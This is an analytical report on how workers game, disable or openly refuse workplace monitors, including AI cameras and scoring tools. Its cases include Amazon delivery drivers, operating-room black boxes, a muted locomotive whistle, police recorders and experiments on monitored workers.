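Workers under observation sometimes hide methods that work better than the official ones. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a huge mobile phone factory in southern China, where managers could see every assembly line from across the floor. He placed three Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary workers, and only three senior managers knew who they were. Experienced workers quickly taught the students a fast way to do each job, as well as the official way to use whenever a manager came near.

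The workers had found quicker ways to attach labels, and some checked two phones at once. They put extra people at stations meant for one person. Many wore a protective glove on only one hand or cut off the fingertips. One worker wrote 240 on the hourly output whiteboard every hour without looking at the computer's count. The factory paid a flat rate per shift, so they weren't doing this for money. The suggestion boxes stayed empty, and the workers told the students that explaining an improvement to managers took too much effort and could get them into trouble.

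Bernstein then hung curtains around two of the 16 lines for five months. Each line had a day and a night crew, so four crews worked behind curtains and 28 without them. Average output rose from 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour behind the curtains and stayed at about 219 on the other lines. He estimated the gain at about 15 to 25 units an hour, depending on the statistical model. Its exact size is uncertain because only two lines had curtains, but the effect persisted in a stricter test that reduced each crew's record to one average before the curtains and one after. The curtained workers began learning each other's jobs, and they said they could now fix small problems at once, try out ideas and stop wasting time on looking obedient.

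The official procedures were a proxy for efficient production, and workers who followed them under observation met that measure at the expense of efficiency. After the curtain went up, managers could no longer see how people worked, but the factory's computers still counted output and defects on every line. The workers put the real count on screens inside the curtain so that they could keep track of it, and put the whiteboard with its smooth hourly figures outside.

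A hospital can't simply copy this. If a shortcut damages phones, the defect count will rise within hours, but a shortcut that gives one patient in several thousand the wrong drug may go unnoticed for months. The hospital therefore has to monitor how people work as well as the results. But a supervisor who punishes every departure from procedure may never learn which ones are dangerous and which are improvements.

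### Delivery contractors and the safety score

Operators don't always decide for themselves to game a monitor. Peterson's *Amazon is using an app to track and score delivery workers* describes Mentor, an app that companies delivering packages for Amazon have used to rate drivers from 0 to 850. The app takes off points for hard braking, rapid acceleration, swerving around corners, speeding and using a phone.

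In 2021, Amazon drivers told Motherboard that supervisors had asked them to turn off the app that monitored their driving so they could finish their routes faster. The drivers worked in five states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon drivers say they were told to turn off driving monitor app*, and Motherboard saw a message in which a Detroit dispatcher told a driver to sign out. These accounts don't show how common the practice was. Turning the app off disabled the monitoring, but the aim was to game the score, since the app couldn't record speeding while it was off.

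The contractors had conflicting incentives. Vice's *Amazon drivers are instructed to drive recklessly to meet delivery quotas* reports that Amazon paid them extra for each package and gave them bonuses for safe driving, as recorded by the Mentor app. Drivers had to deliver more than 400 packages in a 10-hour shift, or one every 90 seconds, including driving time. The owner of a delivery company near Seattle said that firms telling drivers to turn off the app wanted a perfect score and the bonus that came with it. The owner called this unethical, but also complained that Amazon didn't pay contractors fairly for what it asked of them.

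If a driver crashes while signed out on a dispatcher's orders, disciplining the driver does not remove the cause. Truckers whose electronic logging devices record their driving hours can face a similar conflict between the schedule and the rule. Some of the Amazon drivers also complained about the score itself. According to Multichannel Merchant's *Amazon Ups Surveillance of Contract Drivers*, drivers said Mentor counted legitimate activities as risky, which lowered their scores and sometimes led to people losing their jobs. Amazon described the app as a safety tool.

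In 2021 Amazon also started installing AI cameras in delivery vans. Fortune's *Amazon delivery driver breaks down AI surveillance in vans* (2023) reports that the cameras have four lenses, record all the time and flag 16 kinds of violation, including distracted driving and failing to stop at a stop sign. One driver complained that she had to pull over to take a sip of coffee. Constant recording should make it harder for drivers to hide speeding by signing out of an app, but it doesn't reduce the number of packages they have to deliver, and stopping for coffee leaves them even less time to do it.

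### Whether a better model ends gaming

A better model can make some kinds of gaming much harder, and people have less reason to fake a signal when faking it takes as much effort as doing the work. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes comes closer to measuring attention than a sensor in the steering wheel. A camera above a sink, like those some hospitals use for video auditing with team feedback, can show whether someone washed their hands or just pressed the dispenser.

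But even an accurate model measures only a proxy for the goal. A driver can look straight ahead while thinking about something else, a surgeon can say "left eye" without looking, and a police officer can recite the phrases that Truleo rewards. Few studies of AI scoring have looked directly for gaming. Koppel and colleagues predicted in 2008 that every change in barcode technology would produce new workarounds, and that more advanced functions would probably create more opportunities for them.

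If an employer kept the scoring rule secret, operators who get live alerts could probably work it out before long by experimenting. The Tesla drivers needed less than a month. Secrecy also defeats one purpose of a score, since operators who don't know why their score fell can't learn from it.

The economics of a shortcut help to show what a better model can and can't do. Leaving conscience aside, a shortcut pays when

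value of the time saved > chance of detection × penalty

A better monitoring model raises the chance of detecting a shortcut but doesn't remove the reason for taking it. Suppose a nurse needs two minutes to scan a patient's barcode at the bedside because the cart doesn't fit through the door, but only 30 seconds to scan a copy. On a round of eight patients, the shortcut saves 12 minutes. If the hospital adds a camera that catches every fake scan, the nurse will stop faking, but she will still be 12 minutes short and may make up the time by rushing something the camera doesn't score. If the hospital instead buys a small scanner that takes 40 seconds at the bedside, the shortcut saves only 80 seconds per round, and even a weak monitor might be enough to deter it.

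So a better model is most likely to reduce gaming for personal convenience, when the operator has the time and equipment to comply. It does little about a dead battery, and it could make matters worse if it blocks the only way to give an urgent drug. It also won't stop a manager from demanding both a perfect score and an impossible schedule. In that case the employer has to change the schedule, or at least hold the manager responsible for the shortcuts that the schedule causes.

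An employer can look for gaming by tracking a second measure that carries no reward. Where nurses scan patients' barcodes before giving medication, this could be the number of mismatches the system catches per 1,000 scans. A copy of a patient's barcode matches the prescription even when the wrong patient is in the bed, so scanning copies hides mismatches. If the scan rate rises to 95% while the system catches far fewer mismatches, nurses may have become more careful, or they may be scanning copies instead of patients. Someone should visit the ward to find out which.

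## Disabling and refusing: recorders in operating rooms, cabs and police cars

Operators who game a monitor leave it running but feed it a misleading signal. Others disable the monitor, usually in secret, or openly refuse to work under it. Surgical teams did both when hospitals began to install operating-room recorders. Train crews, police officers and nurses had already disabled much simpler devices.

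### What the OR Black Box records

Teodor Grantcharov, a professor of surgery at Stanford, modelled the OR Black Box on aircraft flight recorders, and his company, Surgical Safety Technologies, sells it. According to MIT Technology Review's *What using artificial intelligence to help monitor surgery can teach us*, panoramic cameras and ceiling microphones record the whole room. The system also collects data from the anaesthesia monitors and can add video from a camera inside the patient. By mid-2024, almost 40 institutions in the United States, Canada and Western Europe were using it.

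*Implementation of the Operating Room Black Box Research Program*, an account of the rollout at the Ottawa Hospital in Canada, describes how both expert raters and algorithms analyse the recordings. Among other things, the system counts how often the door opens and how many conversations have nothing to do with the operation. At UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, a model reviews the video to score how well teams carry out the surgical checklist. The comparison with aviation is a little misleading, because investigators usually turn to a flight recorder after a crash. The OR Black Box also analyses routine operations, so it examines the work of surgeons who have harmed nobody.

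Grantcharov realised early on that surgeons would use the device only if they felt protected from repercussions. The software therefore blurs faces, distorts voices and deletes recordings within 30 days. Until then, hospital administrators can still see the room number, the time of the operation and the patient's medical record number. Anyone with those details and the staff rota could probably identify the blurred figures. Christopher Mantyh of Duke University Hospital, which uses the data to check the timing of antibiotics, says there is a sense that "Big Brother is watching".

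### Sabotage at Long Island Jewish

Long Island Jewish Medical Center in New York began piloting the recorder in 2019. People there turned cameras around or deliberately unplugged them, and some surgeons and other staff refused to work in the rooms. Simar Bajaj reported in MIT Technology Review in June 2024 that surgeons took up to six months to get used to the cameras. The pilot went more smoothly after managers explained to staff, one at a time, that the system removed identities and deleted the recordings automatically.

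The conversations may have won people over. But six months is also long enough for staff to stop noticing a camera without approving of it, or to see that nobody has been punished because of one. The people who objected most could have moved to other rooms. The published account doesn't include how many cameras people disabled or how many staff refused.

The Ottawa Hospital took more care from the start. It sought support from its leaders, recruited champions among patients, nurses, anaesthetists and surgeons, and interviewed people about their views of the recorder. That may have prevented trouble, but the two hospitals differ in too many ways for a fair comparison.

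Unplugging a recorder does no immediate harm to the patient, because reviewers don't watch the video until later, but it limits what the hospital can learn. If people mostly unplug cameras before operations they expect to go badly, the remaining recordings will make surgery look safer than it is. Open refusal can also distort the sample, since the teams that agree to work in the recorded rooms may be the more confident ones.

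### Whether recording helps patients

Staff can reasonably ask what a recorder does for patients, and so far nobody can answer with much confidence. In *Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency*, Siegel, Rotärmel and colleagues (2025) searched for every clinical study of surgical recorders that combine several sources of data. They found 17, all of them on the OR Black Box and almost all from North America. None was a randomised trial, and Grantcharov co-authored 13. Many were small and short, and one covered a single patient, so the reviewers couldn't rule out that teams had behaved better because they knew about the cameras.

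The recorder captures things that hospital records miss. Researchers compared recordings of 131 keyhole operations at a Canadian hospital with the written notes on injuries from the needle that surgeons insert blind to inflate the abdomen. The video also showed near misses, which the hospital could discuss before a similar event hurt somebody. Siegel and colleagues pooled five studies and found about one distraction a minute. They estimated 0.15 errors a minute, but the margin of uncertainty ran from slightly below zero, which is impossible, to 0.31.

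The evidence closest to showing a benefit to patients comes from Dallas. *The OR Black Box* (Al Abbas, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) scored 3,879 planned operations at 81% for compliance with the checklist, 84% for engagement and 67% for quality. *An operating room black box analysis* (Al Abbas, Meier and colleagues, 2024) covered 4,581 patients and found that when teams had performed the checklist better, fewer patients died or went to intensive care, and patients left hospital sooner.

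That finding is more about the checklist than the recorder. All 4,581 patients had surgery in rooms with recorders, so the study can't show how they would have fared without one. A team fighting to save a patient has no time to stop and talk at the end of an operation, and that patient is more likely to die than a stable one whatever the team says. Statistical adjustment may not fully remove that difference.

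More recent work hasn't settled whether recorders help patients. The Copenhagen study by Møller and colleagues, which Grantcharov co-authored, measured how well teams did their checks, not whether patients recovered better. A convincing trial would count complications after switching recorders on in different operating rooms at randomly chosen times, as the Saudi sepsis trial did with its alert on hospital wards. Until someone runs one, surgeons are right to say the benefit is unproven, although that alone doesn't justify unplugging a camera.

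### What surgical staff and patients say

Slosse, Allemang--Trivalle and colleagues (2026) surveyed 699 French professionals and 132 patients for *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room*. Among surgical staff, 53.6% were mistrustful about working in a room with a recorder, as were 62.7% of anaesthesia staff. Fewer than a quarter of each group were enthusiastic. Of those who opened the questionnaire, 21.7% of surgical staff and 36.3% of anaesthesia staff responded, so the response rate among everyone invited must have been lower. People with strong feelings may have been the most likely to finish it.

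Most of the same people also thought recording would help education and training, including 86.9% of surgical staff and 75.4% of anaesthesia staff. Their fears were mostly about who else would use the recordings. More than 80% of both groups expected surveillance and control by superiors, and more than three-quarters feared that someone would use the data against them in a legal dispute. About 70% thought recording would spoil relations between colleagues.

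Only 77 of the 699 had worked with a recorder themselves, so most were predicting how they would feel. Some of that mistrust might fade with experience, as it seems to have done on Long Island, but it might also harden if the first recording to reach a manager led to a reprimand. More surgical staff (53%) than anaesthesia staff (38.4%) were hopeful that precautions could avoid the risks. Nurses were generally more positive about the benefits than doctors. For example, 82% of scrub nurses and 65.6% of surgeons thought recording would help optimise professional practice.

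Among the French patients, 84.8% were in favour. Patient associations distributed the questionnaire, and more than a third of respondents had suffered a complication of surgery or anaesthesia, so they may not be typical. Of the patients with a complication, 70.2% wanted recordings to be available as legal evidence, compared with 47.1% of the others. Injured patients are most attracted to the use that most surgical staff fear, so reassurance cannot satisfy both groups.

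Patients elsewhere are even more willing. In *The OR black box in urology*, Risch, Hügelmann and colleagues (2026) asked patients awaiting surgery at a German university hospital whether they would consent to having video of their operation stored. Of the 316 who answered, 304 (96.2%) agreed, including all 181 with cancer. Each patient's surgeon handed out the questionnaire during the consent talk before the operation. The answers were anonymous, but patients may still have preferred not to disappoint their surgeon. Risch and colleagues also cite a Danish study with 98% acceptance. Most of the German patients attached conditions, and 84.5% wanted the video anonymised before any transfer.

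Nurses have mixed views of operating room recorders. Nippak, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Operating Room Black Box (ORBB)*, surveyed all 50 nurses on one unit of a Toronto teaching hospital in 2022, and all of them responded. Overall, 58% agreed that the recorder could improve the safety culture, but only 40% agreed that it would improve team communication, while 42% disagreed. Most of the nurses (88%) had never used one. A nurse who championed the project handed out the questionnaires after staff meetings, which helps to explain the full response rate and may have made some nurses less critical in their answers.

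Only nine of the 50 wrote comments, and several were bleak. One nurse said staff might see the recorder "as a way to punish team members". Another worried about lawsuits, and a third expected nurses to become anxious and distracted, which could harm patients. One comment described having to agree to the recorder or lose the right to work in the room. Nine volunteers can't represent the unit, but their comments describe worries that a middling score on a seven-point scale may not show.

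*Interprofessional staff perspectives on the adoption of OR black box technology* (Campbell, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) reports two surveys at a Dallas hospital with recorders in five of its 59 operating rooms. The first, on teamwork in general, went to 334 people, and between 21% and 23% gave usable answers, depending on which of the published counts is right. The second asked 157 people open questions about the recorder, and 47 (29.9%) replied, nearly two-thirds of them doctors. The benefits they mentioned most often were quality improvement, patient safety and objective review of cases. They also wanted a constructive culture and a proper plan for introducing the device.

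It isn't clear how many of the 47 had used it, because the text of the study gives 37 but the table gives 10, all of them doctors. In the teamwork survey, the six doctors who answered rated leadership at about 76 out of 100, while the 36 operating-room nurses rated it below 50. If nurses elsewhere have as little faith in their managers, a manager's promise not to misuse the recordings won't reassure them much.

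None of these surveys asked people whether they had disabled a recorder. A surgeon who mistrusts the camera may complain but still work under it for years, and one person is enough to unplug it.

### The muted whistle at Chase

On 4 January 1987 three Conrail locomotives ran past a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, into the path of an Amtrak passenger train travelling at more than 120 miles an hour. The Amtrak engineer and 15 passengers died. The leading Conrail locomotive had a cab whistle that was supposed to sound if the engineer failed to acknowledge a change to a more restrictive signal. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Rear-End Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94, the Colonial* (1988), somebody had muffled the whistle so thoroughly that investigators couldn't hear it over another locomotive's idling engine.

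In its finding of probable cause, the Board gave more weight to other failures. Marijuana had impaired the Conrail engineer, and neither the regulator nor the railways had required equipment that would stop a train automatically. The muted whistle was one of four contributing factors. It was a simple live alert with no trained model, but crews can also mute an AI drowsiness warning in a cab.

Nobody ever found out who muted the whistle. The two crew members had enough time to do it, but so did others, because the last documented test of the locomotive's signal equipment was on 16 December, almost three weeks earlier. The whistle had to be loud enough to carry over the engine, and it measured 95 to 105 decibels when investigators freed it. The Board thought that such a shrill sound could at times be irritating, which suggests a possible motive.

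Conrail's supervisors had not approved of muting the whistles, but they had done little to detect it. After the crash, federal inspectors reportedly found six to eight more muted whistles on the company's locomotives. A Conrail superintendent remembered several cases in which someone had removed the whistle altogether. Inspection reports showed that staff in Chicago had repeatedly failed to do the required signal tests, and the supervisors who could read those reports had not acted on them.

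Managers at Amtrak, which owned the line, gave supervisors a reason to avoid operational checks. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1988), a letter to the company, cited a 1984 federal assessment in which some supervisors said they expected to be disciplined if a check delayed a train. Amtrak's records showed that the engineer who died had undergone about four checks a year, but none in 1985 or 1986 tested whether he would obey a restrictive signal.

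The Conrail crew said that they had tested the equipment before leaving the yard and had heard a faint whistle. But the locomotive's event recorder, which nobody had disabled, showed that the locomotive had not moved in the way a full test required. The crew may have muted the whistle themselves. The NTSB suggested that if they didn't know it was muted, the engineer may have been relying on a warning that could not sound.

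Secretly disabling a live alert is particularly dangerous when someone else takes over, because only the person who silenced it knows to watch the signals more carefully. In 1979 a brakeman on the Union Pacific Railroad muted the whistle in a locomotive, and a different crew later took over the train. The new crew passed a restrictive signal near Ramsey, Wyoming, and hit another train, killing two crew members.

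Union Pacific then changed its equipment so that the brakes came on automatically if an engineer failed to acknowledge a more restrictive signal. Muting the whistle no longer let a train continue past an unacknowledged warning. Conrail's 1,300 road freight locomotives still had no such backup in 1987. The Board also objected to keeping the whistle and the cut-off controls where a crew could reach them without leaving the cab. The federal ban on tampering with locomotive cameras, which came much later, relies on deterrence, whereas automatic braking makes tampering with the whistle less dangerous even if nobody is caught.

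### Patrol cars in Los Angeles and Chicago

Police officers have disabled recorders because the recordings can be used to judge them. In April 2014 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that officers had removed patrol car parts needed to record their voices. In one South Los Angeles division, about half of the estimated 80 cars were affected. The recorders did not use AI, and nobody identified the officers responsible.

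Commanders had known since the previous summer. They chose not to look for culprits, in part because many officers had shared the cars, and instead warned officers against tampering and ordered an equipment check at the start and end of every shift. They did not tell the civilian commission that oversees the department until months later. The department later said that only one more part had gone missing, which suggests the checks worked. With an inspection at each handover, a missing part could be traced to one crew rather than to everyone who had driven the car that month. But by not investigating, the commanders gave up the chance to learn what the officers had been afraid of. Some may have been hiding misconduct, and others may just have disliked having their small talk on tape.

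In Chicago, the problem became public after a police officer killed a teenager, Laquan McDonald, in October 2014 and the dashboard video turned out to have no usable sound. In January 2016, the news site DNAinfo Chicago reported that about 80% of the department's roughly 850 dashboard systems were not recording audio. The department blamed operator error and, in some cases, intentional destruction. The 80% therefore includes broken and incorrectly operated equipment and is not a rate of sabotage.

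Supervisors who listened to the recordings could hardly have missed a failure on that scale. They evidently tolerated silent video for a long time, whether or not they knew why it was silent. The department disciplined some officers, with suspensions of up to three days, only after the McDonald video had caused a national scandal. A silent dashboard camera, unlike an unplugged camera in an operating room, can deprive a member of the public of the only independent evidence of what an officer said, and it can also hurt an officer who is telling the truth.

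Both cities show how easily tampering can be mistaken for an ordinary fault. If a department is slow to repair its recorders, an officer who breaks one can expect nobody to notice. Routine checks make tampering harder to pass off as a fault, and they also find genuine faults such as flat batteries and loose cables. The same would be true of an AI camera in a truck or an operating room.

### Location badges in hospitals

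Jill Fisher and Torin Monahan studied radio-based tracking systems in US hospitals and described staff who threw away the badges that reported their location. A hospital may buy such a system to find a nurse quickly in an emergency, but the same data can show how long she spent in the break room. The staff objected to this kind of surveillance. The badges recorded where people were and used no trained model to judge their work.

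A badge is easier to get rid of than a camera, and its loss is easier to excuse because people often lose badges by accident. A supervisor who doesn't much like the system either can accept that explanation and issue another badge, though this would not remove the reason for discarding badges. It is therefore hard to say how far managers tolerated the practice or what, if anything, ended it.

Hospital staff don't always reject tracking. In the hand-washing study, caregivers wore radio badges that also recorded what individuals did, but the hospitals used them for a purpose nurses would recognise as part of their job. Staff may accept close monitoring of hand washing and still resent a system that can time their breaks.

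### Police unions and AI review

Disputes over AI review of body-camera footage have been more open. Police unions have objected that software such as Truleo amounts to spying on their members. Seattle's police department tried Truleo but dropped it after the officers' union complained. Officers in the Arizona trial had similar worries, but their departments went ahead.

The unions' concern about accuracy is reasonable, since software that confuses speakers could give an officer a bad score for something a suspect said. A department can address this by having a person check the footage before anyone acts on a score. An objection to any routine review is harder to address, because without software, supervisors see so little of the footage that most bad encounters will go unseen unless somebody complains. Most good encounters will go unseen too, and a union might want its members to get credit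 for those.

Supervisors don't really tolerate or forbid this kind of resistance, because bargaining is a legitimate part of a union's work. It ends with a decision to drop the tool or an agreement on how to use it. The danger is that the public takes no part in the bargaining. A union and a police chief may both find it convenient to stop reviewing footage, without consulting the people who appear in it.

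### What open refusal achieves

Someone who openly refuses to work under a recorder can explain why, and the employer can respond. When someone secretly unplugs a camera, the hospital can't tell whether they feared a lawsuit, disliked the surgeon's boss or worried about the patient's privacy, and each of these calls for a different remedy. Managers have to find the person before they can talk to them, and the search is likely to frighten everyone else.

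Refusal also doesn't mislead anyone about whether the monitor is working. If an engineer refuses to take out a locomotive because the whistle is unbearable, the next engineer can find out about the problem, but if he mutes the whistle, the next engineer may rely on it. For live alerts, this is the strongest reason to prefer open objection. The deception is less dangerous with recorded review, but a hospital that knows a team has declined can leave that team out of its figures instead of wondering why a video is missing.

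An open dispute can also produce an agreement that outlasts the manager who signed it. Staff at Faulkner Hospital in Boston openly disputed recording in the operating room by filing a grievance. Secretly disabling a recorder gives one person some relief for one shift, and managers who discover it will probably respond with locks, inspections and penalties rather than concessions.

But refusing openly takes more courage, and not everyone is equally free to do it. A surgeon whom the hospital can't easily replace may be able to insist on another room, but the Toronto nurse thought she had to agree or be barred. Where people expect to be punished for objecting, some will comply unhappily and others will unplug the cameras. A hospital that doesn't want staff to disable its cameras therefore has to make it reasonably safe to refuse, even though some people will then do so.

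## Autonomy and fairness: what experiments on monitored workers show

A nurse who ignores a bad alert or scans a copied barcode may stop once the hospital fixes the tool. Some psychologists argue that people also resist monitoring that works well, because they don't like to feel controlled. The psychologists have tested this mostly on students, office staff and online workers, so their results apply only partly to surgeons or train drivers.

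### The argument, premise by premise

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, base their experiments on an argument with three premises:

1. Monitoring lowers people's felt autonomy, their sense of choosing their own actions. Someone who expects rewards or punishments for what a monitor records feels bound to behave in particular ways.
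2. People who lose autonomy want to win it back. Psychologists call this reactance.
3. They win it back by resisting. They do what the rule forbids, neglect what it requires or criticise whoever imposed it.

If all three are true, monitoring causes some of the misconduct that employers buy it to prevent.

Each premise can fail. A pilot who trained with a flight recorder may feel no less free with one on board. A trucker may resent a camera but put up with it for the pay. People determined to regain control can do so without breaking a rule, for example by filing a grievance. Whether they break rules matters most for safety and is the hardest part to test, because researchers can't let surgeons sabotage a real monitor. Most experiments count milder acts as resistance, such as complaining on a feedback form.

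### Small average effects

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have estimated how electronic monitoring affects workers. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples from 63 studies, the oldest from 1986. It reported each effect as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

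| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Rule-breaking | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Rule-breaking here includes slacking off, wasting the employer's resources and humiliating colleagues.

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for roughly 1.2% of the variation in stress (0.11 squared). If one monitored and one unmonitored worker were picked at random from groups of equal size, the monitored worker would be the more stressed about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring had no effect. For rule-breaking, the figure is about 55%. The researchers point out that small effects may still add up when monitoring lasts for hours a day over many years.

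Results also varied widely around these averages. The true correlation between monitoring and rule-breaking had a standard deviation of 0.16 across studies, nearly twice its average. If the correlations follow a bell curve, monitoring is associated with less rule-breaking in almost three out of ten settings. An employer can't assume that its own monitor will have the average effect.

The rule-breaking figures don't establish that monitoring was the cause, either. Only one of the 11 samples came from a laboratory. Most of the workplace studies compared people who happened to be monitored with people who weren't, and a company that already has a theft problem is more likely to install cameras. The researchers also had to rely on employees' reports about themselves or their co-workers.

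*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) is an early conference version of the other meta-analysis, which was published in 2022 and covers 94 samples and 23,461 people. In the early version, the team found that monitoring tended to cause stress whatever form it took, and that monitoring without an explicit purpose brought no gain in performance. Workers had more positive attitudes when the employer monitored them openly and less invasively. The two teams probably drew on many of the same studies, so their agreement about stress is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

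The lack of any average effect on performance is weak evidence against a narrow safety check, even if it looks bad for monitoring in general. Siegel, König and Lazar deliberately left out studies of hand washing, because it is a single, well-defined act and most jobs involve many. Electronic monitoring has produced some of its clearest gains in hand washing. A model that checks whether a surgical team has paused before the first incision is more like a hand-washing monitor than like software that counts a clerk's keystrokes.

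### Feedback, targets and the laboratory problem

Monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress when the system gave workers feedback, compared with −0.02 when it gave none. This difference may be due less to the feedback than to the fact that people in real workplaces had jobs to lose, so it may not count against live alerts as much as it seems to. All 11 of the samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from real workplaces. Across all the studies of stress, the correlation was 0.16 in workplaces and zero in laboratories.

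Performance targets also seemed to make monitoring more unpleasant. The correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.25 where workers had a target and −0.08 where they did not, though only two samples included a target. Targets can still change what operators do. Siegel, König and Lazar cite an experiment in which airline captains saved the most fuel when they had to cut their consumption to a set limit.

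They also wanted to compare monitoring meant to help the worker with monitoring meant to help the employer, but too few studies had tested the first kind for them to conclude anything about stress or job satisfaction. Schlund and Zitek later tested this difference directly, and also tested whether people object more to AI than to a human supervisor.

### Human and algorithmic monitors

People often doubt that an algorithm can take circumstances into account. One student, describing exams that software monitored for cheating, said, "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now." By contrast, people tend to overestimate how well another person understands their intentions. Schlund and Zitek therefore expected AI monitoring to feel more restrictive than human monitoring and to provoke more resistance.

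In the first study, 107 Americans recalled one occasion when a person had monitored and evaluated them, and another when AI had. On seven-point scales, they rated their autonomy at 2.81 under AI and 3.32 under a person. Their desire to resist, which included wanting to game or avoid the monitor, averaged 3.54 under AI and 2.93 under a person. But the occasions may have differed in other ways, since someone might have compared a tolerant boss with software that had accused them of cheating.

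The next experiment removed that problem. It put 157 university students into groups on Zoom and asked them to think up themes for an amusement park. A research assistant monitored some groups, and an "AI Technology Feed" supposedly monitored the others. The feed was actually a Zoom account the researchers had created. After three minutes, every group received a message telling it to come up with more ideas. The students then spent five minutes inventing attractions on their own. Those supposedly monitored by AI came up with 6.1 attractions on average, compared with 8.4 for those monitored by the assistant. Afterwards, 31% of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of the others.

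Some of that gap may have come from how the experiment was set up. The AI account stayed in the meeting throughout and sent its message in writing, while the assistant dropped in and spoke. Schlund and Zitek repeated the experiment with 117 people and made the two conditions as similar as they could. The AI group still produced fewer ideas, 6.2 against 7.7. Criticism fell to 12% in the AI group, only seven people, and to zero in the assistant group.

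The loss of autonomy statistically accounted for the criticism but not for the lower output. The students monitored by AI may have produced less because they were uneasy or found it hard to concentrate, rather than because they were holding back ideas in protest. The difference would matter in an operating room, because a surgeon who can't concentrate under a camera needs a different remedy from one who is deliberately resisting it.

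None of the experiments had an unmonitored group, so they can't show how much resistance comes from monitoring itself. They do show that people react worse to being monitored by AI than by a person, at least in these conditions.

### Monitoring to judge and monitoring to teach

In their largest experiment, Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people online to imagine selling things by phone in a call centre, where either an algorithm or a person would analyse a sample of their calls. Half the participants read that the purpose was to evaluate their performance, and the other half that it was to give them feedback to help them improve.

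| What participants imagined | Felt autonomy (1 to 7) | Intention to quit (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, to evaluate | 2.49 | 5.20 |
| Person, to evaluate | 2.85 | 4.92 |
| Algorithm, to develop | 3.18 | 4.34 |
| Person, to develop | 3.03 | 4.55 |

The purpose of the monitoring mattered more than whether an algorithm or a person did it. When an algorithm did the monitoring, changing the purpose from evaluation to development lowered participants' intention to quit by 0.86 points. Replacing the algorithm with a person when the purpose was evaluation lowered it by only 0.28 points, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the purpose was development, participants no longer preferred a human monitor.

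*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reports five other experiments, in which participants were more willing to accept tracking by technology alone than by people. Participants expected less negative judgement from a machine, which gave them a greater sense of autonomy.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Schlund and Zitek say the earlier experiments took place in more developmental settings, and use a smartwatch to explain why that matters. If the watch fails to count a bicycle ride, an owner who is only trying to get fit can ignore the mistake. But if an insurer uses the count to set her premium, she is stuck with the wrong number. Similarly, a truck driver might welcome a drowsiness camera run by an algorithm if it only beeps at him and keeps no record, since no person sees him yawn. He might dread it if every beep goes to the fleet manager and nobody has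 asked him why he yawned.

Calling a system developmental helps only if workers believe it. Participants in the call-centre experiment had no reason to doubt what they read, but nurses who have seen a manager use "training" data in a disciplinary hearing have good reason to doubt such a label. Schlund and Zitek warn of extensive backlash if an employer promises development and then evaluates people anyway. They also acknowledge that some tools, such as facial recognition meant to catch misconduct, would be hard to present as helping the people they monitor.

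How supervisors use monitoring once it is running also seems to matter. *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which performance fell and misconduct rose when supervisors used monitoring to control their staff. The researchers contrast this with supervisors who used the data for developmental feedback.

### Feeling less responsible

Monitoring could also lead workers to break rules even if they don't want to rebel. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) argues that people under surveillance break rules because they feel less responsible for what they do and leave it to whoever is watching to keep them honest.

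The researchers first surveyed more than 100 US employees. Those whose employers monitored them were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. As with the meta-analysis, the misconduct may have come before the monitoring, so the team ran an experiment. They gave another 200 employees a series of tasks, told half of them they would be under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. Those who believed they were being monitored were more likely to cheat, and more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behavior.

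This is stronger evidence than most because the participants actually cheated and the researchers chose which of them to tell about the surveillance. Thiel and colleagues acknowledge, though, that monitoring has reduced theft by restaurant workers, who face a quick penalty for one specific act. Monitoring may deter the acts it can detect but lower people's standards in other behavior.

Reactance and loss of responsibility suggest different remedies. A worker who is fighting for control may calm down if the employer offers a real say in how the monitor works, but one who has stopped feeling responsible has to start making the decision again. A nurse who assumes that the sepsis model would have warned her about a deteriorating patient is relying on it too much, not resisting it, and giving her a vote on the alert threshold won't necessarily make her check the patient.

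Monitored participants were less likely to cheat when they felt fairly treated. The researchers varied how respectfully the administrator dealt with participants and whether participants received the cash reward they had been promised. A hospital owes far more than this to a surgeon whose career may depend on a recording, but even these modest courtesies had an effect on people doing a short task for strangers.

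### Data without context

Fairness also depends on what the data leave out. An accelerometer in a truck registers hard braking but not the child who ran into the road, and a driver who loses points for braking will reasonably feel wronged. Researchers call this loss of context decontextualisation.

van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, surveyed 435 European crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, in three waves. Workers who perceived more algorithmic surveillance had less trust, felt less fairly treated and worried more about privacy. Those attitudes in turn were related to whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, alter it or resist it. When workers felt that the system ignored context, the damage to trust and fairness was worse, but the effect on privacy concerns was weaker.

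The effect may be weaker because a number without context reveals less about a person. If so, employers face a trade-off between context and privacy. A camera that shows the child in the road would clear the driver, but it would also film him eating lunch. Adding sound to an operating-room video could explain why a team skipped a pause, but it could also record a private conversation. Letting people explain a bad score may be a less intrusive way to restore some of the context, provided that someone who can change the score listens.

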